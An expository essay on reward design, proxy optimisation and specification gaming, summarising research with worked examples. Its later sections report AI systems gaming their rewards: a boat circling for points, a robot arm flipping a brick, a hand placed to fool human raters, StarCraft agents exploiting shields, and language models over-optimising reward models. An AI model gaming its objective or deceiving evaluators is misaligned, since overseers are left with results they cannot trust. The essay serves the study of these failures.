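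Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put an engineer in the place of evolution. The designer has an objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, and gives the agent an internal reward to learn from. The internal reward is therefore the written loss with its sign flipped, and the objective reward supplies the task metric. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes the designer's choice as

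R* = argmax over R of E[U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩]

Here G(R) is an agent with internal reward R, M is its environment, h is the history of its interaction with M, and U(h) is the designer's objective reward accumulated over that history. The designer picks the R that maximizes the average of U(h). If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the best internal reward can't do worse than the designer's own. Whether any candidate does better doesn't follow from the definition.

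Sorg assumes that designers already know what they want, though this can be hard to find out. For example, someone building a self-driving car may realise only after watching it that driving on the shoulder deserves a penalty. Sorg's assumption makes the work a fair test of the translation view, because the designer has nothing left to translate.

### Worms in three corridors

In one experiment, Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and one of the three dead ends has a worm. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the objective reward is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise.

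The bird can detect its own position, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm in its own cell, but it can't detect worms anywhere else. It keeps no record of which dead ends it has checked since its last meal. It counts how often each action in each situation led to each result, and uses these counts as probabilities to plan far ahead.

Sorg and colleagues considered internal rewards of the form

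β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The expression 1 − 1/c is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9 for an action it last took ten steps ago, so it rewards the bird for doing what it hasn't done lately. After searching for the best pair of weights, they ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged over 200 trials.

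| Agent | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | – | – | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird with the designer's own reward ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, and a bird moving at random ate about 700 times as many.

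The trouble comes from the bird's model of its world. Before its first meal, all actions look equally good, so it wanders at random until it finds a worm. Its counts then imply that walking into that dead end leads to a worm, so it goes back, but finds nothing because the next worm never appears where the last one was. If it found the worm on its first visit, its estimate of the chance of finding one there falls to one in two, then one in three, without ever reaching zero. Its estimate for any corridor where it has never found a worm is exactly zero, so it keeps returning to the same empty dead end. The random bird does better because it never stops visiting the other corridors.

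The best internal reward breaks this loop, since going back and forth along one corridor soon stops earning reward. If the weights described what the designer wants, the designer would, oddly, care more about variety than food, since repeating a move after ten steps earns 0.89 and a meal earns only 0.147. Yet by the designer's measure, this bird did about 65% as well as the unbounded agent, whose learned model tracks the dead ends it has already checked.

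The designer needs this novelty bonus to change the best policy, whereas Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the hints added by their reward shaping leave it unchanged. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, point out that for limited agents the best reward often leads to different long-run behaviour than the designer's own reward would.

### Would a better learner need a different reward?

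A defender of the translation view can object that the bird is badly built, and that a sensible designer would repair its model and leave the reward alone. Sorg and colleagues accept part of this objection, conjecturing that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward different from the designer's. Sorg's thesis gives the reason: the best unlimited agent using the designer's reward already scores as high on that reward as any agent can.

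Another of their experiments fits the conjecture. The bird can see the worm from anywhere, but it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it sometimes needs to plan eight steps ahead to reach a meal. If it can't plan, it acts at random whatever its reward, and if it can plan eight or more steps ahead, the designer's own reward is optimal. In between, a different internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

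So the translation view may be right about ideal learners, but engineers only have limited ones, and a different reward helped under several kinds of limit. In one grid, the bird couldn't tell apart the two cells of a dark room. With the designer's own reward, it repeatedly entered and left the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. With an internal reward that penalised places where the model predicted badly, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step. The same reward worked well in another grid where a strong fan replaced the dark room, so it wasn't merely fitted to one map.

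The researchers invented all these grids to expose particular weaknesses. Their last experiment used a standard problem called Acrobot, in which the designer wants a two-part arm to swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible. Rewarding the height of the tip led to faster learning at every setting of the algorithm except the coarsest.

The scores leave out the computation needed to find a good internal reward, which Sorg and colleagues found by running many simulated agents. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call results of this kind "weak mitigation" because they show only that better rewards exist. The search also gives some support to the translation view, since the designer's worm count decides which internal reward wins. The designer's goal therefore guides the process as a whole, but it does so through the choice of formula, and the formula the agent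 then learns from gives worms a small weight.

### Leaving the designer's priorities out of training

The same thing can happen in supervised learning. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A false alarm is an inconvenience, but a missed case can be fatal. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad. Engineers commonly put such a ratio straight into the loss by multiplying −ln p by 99 for each X-ray with pneumonia.

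Autor and colleagues compared this with a procedure that ignores the ratio until training is over. The engineer trains on the ordinary loss, gets a probability q that the X-ray shows pneumonia, and then converts it:

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A q of 0.01 becomes a p of 0.5. This is reasonable, because a 1% chance of the error that is 99 times as bad balances a 99% chance of the milder one. A q of 0.1 becomes a p of 0.92.

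Both procedures were judged by the weighted loss, though only one of them trained on it. The procedure that trained without the weights had the lower weighted loss at every epoch (one pass through the training data) and in all five runs. Its best weighted loss averaged 0.749, about 7% lower than the 0.805 for training with the weights.

They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with the extra weight on cats. Training without the weights gave a weighted loss 27% lower than training with them. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, they put the extra weight on maple trees, and the loss was 15% lower. The smallest gain was 1.4%, for a lung abnormality called infiltration, where the two procedures' results overlapped across runs.

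Doctors want correct diagnoses rather than a low weighted log loss, so Autor and colleagues also scored the models' decisions, giving more credit for correct answers in the important class. For pneumonia, training without the weights raised this score from 0.292 to 0.309. For infiltration and enlarged hearts it made no difference on average, and for cats it added only 0.001. The case against training on the designer's stated priorities is therefore strong when models are judged by the weighted loss and weaker when they are judged by their decisions.

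Their explanation separates choosing from learning. The weights correctly guide the choice of output given what the model can already tell about an X-ray, but they can weaken the pressure to learn to tell X-rays apart better.

Suppose half of a group of X-rays have a 20% chance of showing pneumonia and the other half an 80% chance, but the model can't yet tell them apart and gives them all 50%. Learning the difference would lower the ordinary loss by 28%, but the weighted loss by only 15%. With the weights, the best output for the whole group is 0.99 before the model learns the difference. Afterwards it is 0.96 for the lower-risk half and 0.997 for the higher-risk half. Because the weights push nearly all the outputs towards 1, reading the X-rays better changes the outputs very little, and gradient descent has a shallower slope to follow.

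This explanation is less certain than the measurements. Autor and colleagues note that the weights can strengthen the pressure to learn at extreme probabilities, and only 0.3% of their training images show pneumonia. They also consider a simpler statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are generally better than weighted ones when the noise in the data is even. But if that were the reason, the unweighted model should do better even when its probabilities aren't converted, and it does significantly worse.

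The last result matters for the translation view because it means the engineer still needs the 99-to-1 ratio, but applies it after training instead of during it. Autor and colleagues warn that some human objectives may not be worth building into the learning algorithm even when people can state them precisely. If they are right, being able to write down a goal isn't enough reason to train on it.

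### What experts write when the goal is easy to write

The researchers in these studies knew how their training formula differed from the goal, and checked the results against the goal. Professional reward designers seldom work so carefully. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) calls it "inherently challenging" to write rewards that encourage the right behaviour and prevent the wrong behaviour.

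Textbooks usually advise that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, quote Sutton and Barto's version of this rule and point out that the same textbook breaks it. One of its agents, Dyna-Q+, gets a bonus of κ√τ, where τ is a number of time steps and κ sets the size of the bonus. This bonus is meant to encourage exploration, like the one that helped the bird.

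Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, 22 of whom had refined it by trial and error. When asked how they evaluated their rewards, 18 said they had watched the trained agent's behaviour, 15 had plotted some measure of performance, and only 6 had plotted the total of the reward they had written. Most of them were clearly judging the reward by something other than its total. This doesn't prove that they didn't care about the total, because it is a poor measure while the reward keeps changing.

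In a separate study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour with a version of Singh's hungry-and-thirsty agent and told them to teach it to eat as much as possible in 200 steps. Most were doctoral students, and all had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have written the goal down exactly by entering 1 for the two combinations without hunger and 0 for the others. All but one added hints, even though any of the available algorithms could learn from the exact reward.

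Of the 30 experts, 16 (53%) wrote a final reward that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by computing the best policy for each expert's reward and counting how much the agent would eat. Of the 30 rewards, 25 gave the right policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

One expert gave the agent a score of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, reasoning that this was the best state, and −1 for being both, the worst. Being thirsty but not hungry scored −0.35, and being hungry but not thirsty scored 0.3. With these scores, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent never eats, but it collects 0.3 at most steps. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that sets out has only about a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty again, and it then scores −1 for every step it is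 both hungry and thirsty.

The expert had ranked the four situations by how good they are, as 83% of the participants did at some point. But the agent maximises a total, so how long it can stay in each situation matters. Only 30% of the participants mentioned anything like this.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning that an expert had tuned the reward so closely to one learning algorithm that it worked badly with others. They used three standard algorithms to test every reward each expert had tried, and counted the expert as overfitting if a discarded reward clearly beat the final one with any of the three. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and settled on one that was valid at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this measure. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and kept one that scored 1,031. The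 test doesn't use the expert's own algorithm and settings, so a reward that fails it may still have been a sensible choice for the agent the expert was training.

Their computer experiments suggest that a reward is rarely good for learners in general. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how much the agent ate, once with a discount of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and the two rankings had almost nothing in common. In a smaller comparison of 107 rewards, the task's own measure, which consists of ones and zeros, was the best reward for two of the four algorithms. Singh and colleagues had found that the same simple reward did very poorly with their agent. As Sorg's experiments suggest, whether a designer should train on the goal seems to depend on the learner as well as the goal.

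### Rewards that favour crashing

Published research also contains mistakes of this kind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, mostly in simulation, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. For nine of the papers, they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stayed parked, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher total to the crash.

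They then calculated how many crashes each reward function would accept before driving became worse than staying parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns −40 and staying parked earns 0. If p is the chance of success, driving and parking are equally good when

10p − 40(1 − p) = 0

so p is 0.8. That means four successful trips for every crash, or one collision per 45 kilometres of driving.

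By this calculation, none of the nine reward functions requires a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a driver does would earn more reward by driving than by parking. Under seven of the nine, the same is true of a car that crashes halfway through every trip. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, to which ordinary road safety doesn't apply, but the gap is too large for either point to matter much.

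The designers may have had a reason to keep the collision penalty small. If the penalty is too large, a car that still drives badly can learn that its best option is never to move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues reply that a suitable penalty would have to grow as the car improved. A designer could start with a small penalty and raise it, while keeping a separate record of how bad a collision really is. Knox and colleagues found little sign of such planning. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that only tends to go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or steering straight. They studied eight of these closely, and none said which part of the reward measured good driving and which part was a hint. All eight research teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

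### Deliberate and mistaken differences

In all four studies the training formula differs from what the designer wants, but the differences don't support the same conclusion. Sorg's designer had the goal in writing and got far more worms by training on something else. Autor's engineer had the exact ratio and got a lower weighted loss by leaving it out of training. These two results show that difficulty in writing down the goal isn't the only reason the written loss differs from it, since a designer can have a good reason to train on something else deliberately.

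The mistakes that Booth and Knox found are what we would expect on the translation view. Someone who makes an error in a foreign language still meant to say something, and the expert whose agent would drink forever may well have intended the four numbers to make it eat as much as possible. A defender of the translation view can call this a failed attempt to write down the goal. But the mistakes do show that we can't read a designer's goal directly from the formula, since a literal reading would imply that several research teams favoured car crashes. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants.

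However, four numbers would have expressed the goal in Booth's study exactly. The experts deliberately departed from it by adding hints to help the agent learn, and many went wrong because they misjudged what the hints would do. A reward function can therefore differ from the goal in both intended and unintended ways.

One way to separate the two is to ask what the designer would do if they learned exactly how the formula and the goal differ. Sorg has no reason to lower the novelty weight after hearing that it outweighs food, because the bird eats more with the higher weight. The expert whose agent stays at the water would presumably change the numbers at once. About half of the participants in Booth's study at some point named an error they had noticed before changing their reward.

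Most of the driving papers don't discuss the difference, so the answer isn't known for them. An exception is the racing-game paper by Jaritz and colleagues, who reported that their cars didn't take the best line around the track, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle. They published their results with that reward.

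## When does pursuing a proxy harm what the designer wants?

Rewarding novelty helped Sorg's bird find worms, but several of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues checked favoured crashing. All these rewards differ from what their designers wanted, so the difference alone doesn't explain the harm.

A proxy can differ from the true reward without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If every reply scores 5 points too high, the best reply still scores highest, however hard a program searches. An error does harm when it favours the behaviour that a search for high scores will find.

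The best-known warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Strathern later generalised this into what is now called Goodhart's law, which states that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. But a measure can get worse and still be worth using, so the law does not establish when pursuing a proxy leaves the designer worse off than not pursuing it.

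### Two features and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model to answer this question, and the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, revised their answer. In the model, the state of the world is a list of n numbers, called features. True utility rises with every feature, while the proxy rises with only some of them and does not depend on the rest. Every feature has a lower bound, and raising any feature uses more of a limited resource. The optimiser moves through the states that satisfy these constraints until the proxy is as high as possible.

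Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. Suppose one of them were above it. Lowering that feature slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. The optimiser could then use those resources to slightly increase a feature that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so it wasn't yet at its maximum.

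In Neth's example there are two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can fall below zero, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state splits the budget equally, with x and y both about 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64. The table shows one path an optimiser could take from (3, 3).

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
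|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At (3, 3) the cost is only 16, so x can rise to 3.58 without any loss of y. After that, x can rise only if y falls. Giving up the first unit of y adds 0.42 to x, the second adds 0.17 and the last adds 0.08. The designer starts with 6 and ends up with 4.25.

Starting at (2, 2) leads to the same corner, but in this case the designer's true utility rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Stopping at (4, 2) would have raised it to 6.

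Ignoring a feature can also be harmless. Neth gives a case where the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither feature can fall below zero, the optimiser ends at (0, 5), with a true utility of 10. No feasible state is better, because a unit of y adds twice as much true utility as a unit of x and counts equally towards the limit.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If none can fall below zero, the best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement gives about 7.07 for each and zero for the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rose at first,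 levelled off and then fell as the system optimized a proxy.

### How bad is it to lose a feature completely?

The theorem shows that ignored features end up at their minimum, but not that this is bad. To show that it can be, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of utility, the states that are within the cost limit and reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world further and further in one direction must eventually exceed the cost limit or push utility below any given level. They prove that, under this condition, pursuing any such proxy can push true utility below any level, provided that some ignored feature has a low enough lower bound.

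Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way, because the result depends on that proviso. The example with x and y satisfies Compactness, yet the designer who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because y can't fall below zero. If y could fall to −5, the same optimiser would end with a true utility of about −0.7.

Compactness is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower bound can satisfy it. If utility can never fall below 0, every state within the cost limit has a utility of at least 0, and the set of those states is unbounded because the condition ignores the features' own lower bounds. But optimising a proxy can still do harm when utility has a lower bound. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order, so the optimiser that starts at (3, 3) still ends up in a worse state.

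Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one ignored feature above its minimum. An optimiser that drives all the ignored features to their minimum then can't reach any of those states. It may still reach a better state than the one it started in, as it does from (2, 2).

Actual Balance holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. It holds from (3, 3), which is worth 6, because the best state with y = 0 is worth only 4.25. It doesn't hold from (2, 2), which is worth 4. Where Actual Balance holds, pursuing the proxy to the end is worse than doing nothing. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant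 papers in exchange for many more, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to explain, because little is left to prove once we know that the optimiser will minimise a feature and that every state with that feature minimised is worse than the present one. The condition is more useful for checking a particular proxy, by asking whether losing the feature entirely would be worse than what we have now. Answering that requires only a ranking of states, whereas Compactness depends on the numerical values assigned to them.

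All these results concern where optimisation ends, and Neth stresses that they don't show how quickly it reaches that point. A training run that stops after a week may never come near the harmful region. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser can always increase the proxy a little by reducing an ignored feature a little. This assumption fails for the engineer's health, which the spam filter's loss ignores, because no setting of the filter's weights can lower the loss by harming the engineer's health.

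### Rewards that rank two policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy could be safe at every step. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If one function is the proxy and the other is the true reward, some change of policy then raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

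Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally isn't hackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it.

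The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. If every stochastic policy is available, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

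The proof is simplest for policies that pick a plan at random and stick to it. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. We can rescale each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Now suppose a third policy scores 0.6 under the proxy and 0.4 under the true reward. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 under both, so it is worse than the third policy under the proxy and better under the true reward. This contradicts the assumption, so each policy's proxy score must equal its true score after rescaling. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to policies that randomise separately at each step, and to sets of policies that all score close to the maximum on the proxy.

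The theorem implies that almost every proxy is hackable, including many good ones. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Their definition counts a disagreement even if it involves a policy that training would never find, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty. The exponential loss is also hackable by this definition, since it can penalise one bad mistake more than seven marginal ones, yet it is a calibrated surrogate. Researchers have to look at what happens as training goes on to find out which hackable proxies do harm.

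### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly for high scores from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels.

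They optimised the proxy score by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance d from the original language model as the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

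For best-of-n, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β sets how soon the gains run out. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 replies. At d = 5 the score is back to its starting value, and beyond that the replies are worse than the original model's. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their scores remained useful at greater distances.

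Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores 2 points above the mean is then only 1 point better than the mean, on average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but replies with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are already far too long.

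The size of rare, extreme errors also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become more common relative to large differences in true quality.

Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows, with several reward models.

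However, training on a proxy can also make a model worse at what the designer wants. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained for legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of training, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points.

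### How far can a designer push?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among replies, K is the allowed KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If M is 300,000 and p is 0.001, the logarithm is about 6.4. Raising K above 6.4 then can't raise the limit on the gain, but it can increase the effect of the proxy's errors.

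Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward rose roughly linearly with √(ln M). This growth is very slow, since √(ln M) increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

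Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that designers imagine some ordinary way of behaving, the base policy, and choose a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. In a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely while drivers on the ramps never reached their destinations.

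Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking if it was optimised for such a proxy and earns less true reward than the base policy. They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each improvement over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the true improvement is at least 0.375. If more training raises the proxy improvement to 1.5 and χ² to 9, the bound falls to −0.375 and no longer rules out harm.

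This suggests subtracting a penalty for χ² from the proxy reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
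| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all four tasks, adding the penalty turned a harmful proxy into a helpful one. In the tomato task, training on the penalised proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. But these results use the penalty strength that performed best on the true reward, and a designer who can't measure that reward couldn't choose the strength this way. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent for the worst case among all rewards with a given correlation with the proxy, and reports better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method.

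Neth suggests pursuing a proxy until things start to get worse, but points out that the decline is hard to notice when the value at stake is hard to measure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a method for finding where the true reward peaks in best-of-n sampling and similar procedures, but calibrating the method requires a sample of true rewards.

Updating the proxy helps only for a while. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a reward model that predicted only an expert's scores. Each update brought the reward model back into line with the expert, but the language model over-optimised it again within 200 steps.

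*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will do catastrophic harm by maximising a fixed proxy for good outcomes, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. It also proves that, with the right limit on optimisation, pursuing a proxy that contains very little of this information can still improve on the starting point. The first result assumes that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The second result shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but not how to find them.

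### Serving a goal without being it

The results of these papers are relevant to whose goal a proxy is, though the papers don't address that question. Two designers might optimise the same reward model, one because she wants good replies and the other because he wants a high score. Until the true reward peaks, further optimisation gives both of them what they want. After that, she would stop the run and he would continue it.

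A proxy can differ from the goal without doing harm. In Neth's harmless case, maximising y leads to the best feasible state, with x at zero. The designer would still accept free extra x, even though the extra x would not change the proxy's value.

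## What does specification gaming show about the designer's goal?

Researchers who study proxies often have a true reward to compare with the proxy. Most designers don't, so they may discover a problem only by watching what the trained system does.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework, without learning anything. A spam filter that sorts mail badly because training stopped too early isn't gaming its specification, since its loss is still high.

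### The boat and the brick

The boat that looped endlessly in a harbour comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The reward was the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the route but not when it advances along the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

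The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players. To see how this can happen, suppose a race lasts two minutes and a boat that follows the course hits 40 targets. A boat that stays in the lagoon and hits three targets every 7.5 seconds hits 48.

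OpenAI took the scoring rule, which favored hitting targets over finishing, from the game itself. The game's human players understand that they are in a race. Using someone else's scoring rule is weaker evidence of a person's goal than writing one.

In another well-known case, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wrote the reward themselves. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When they gave a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack them. So they tried adding 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for getting that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table. They note in their table of rewards that the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it.

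In one version, however, the program measured the brick's position from the wrong point. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, so the arm flipped the brick over, which raised that face, and collected the reward without picking the brick up. In another version, the arm didn't stack the brick because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Popov and colleagues ran into these failures while designing the reward, and their finished system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

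Designers can avoid writing a formula for the task by asking people to judge the results. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which people compare pairs of short video clips, and the agent trains on a reward model fitted to their choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The reward model was fitted to people's own judgements, but it rewarded behaviour that the same people would have rejected if they had seen it from another angle.

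### Flawed rewards and leaky environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them directly from the researchers involved. It separates two sources of gaming. A flawed reward favours something other than what the designers want. A leaky environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets the agent avoid the task, even though the reward is reasonable. The table gives four of the paper's cases, from 2019 to 2024.

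| Task | What earned reward | What the agents did | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II battles | Damaging enemy units or their shields | Let the shields regrow, then damaged them again | Patched the exploit |
| StarCraft II battles, without hints in the reward | Defeating the enemy team | Left the area where they controlled their units, so the game's built-in program fought for them | Stopped the built-in program from taking over |
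| Pokémon Red | Seeing a screen unlike earlier ones | Stayed near animated flowers and water | Raised the threshold for a "new" screen |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying hidden | Ran away forever, holding a wall as cover | Added walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it |

The shields and the flowers are cases of flawed rewards. In the second StarCraft case, the software was at fault, but the reward also didn't fully express the researchers' goal. They did want their team to win, and it won, so the reward as written was satisfied. They still rejected the result because they wanted agents that had learned to fight, and the reward didn't depend on who did the fighting.

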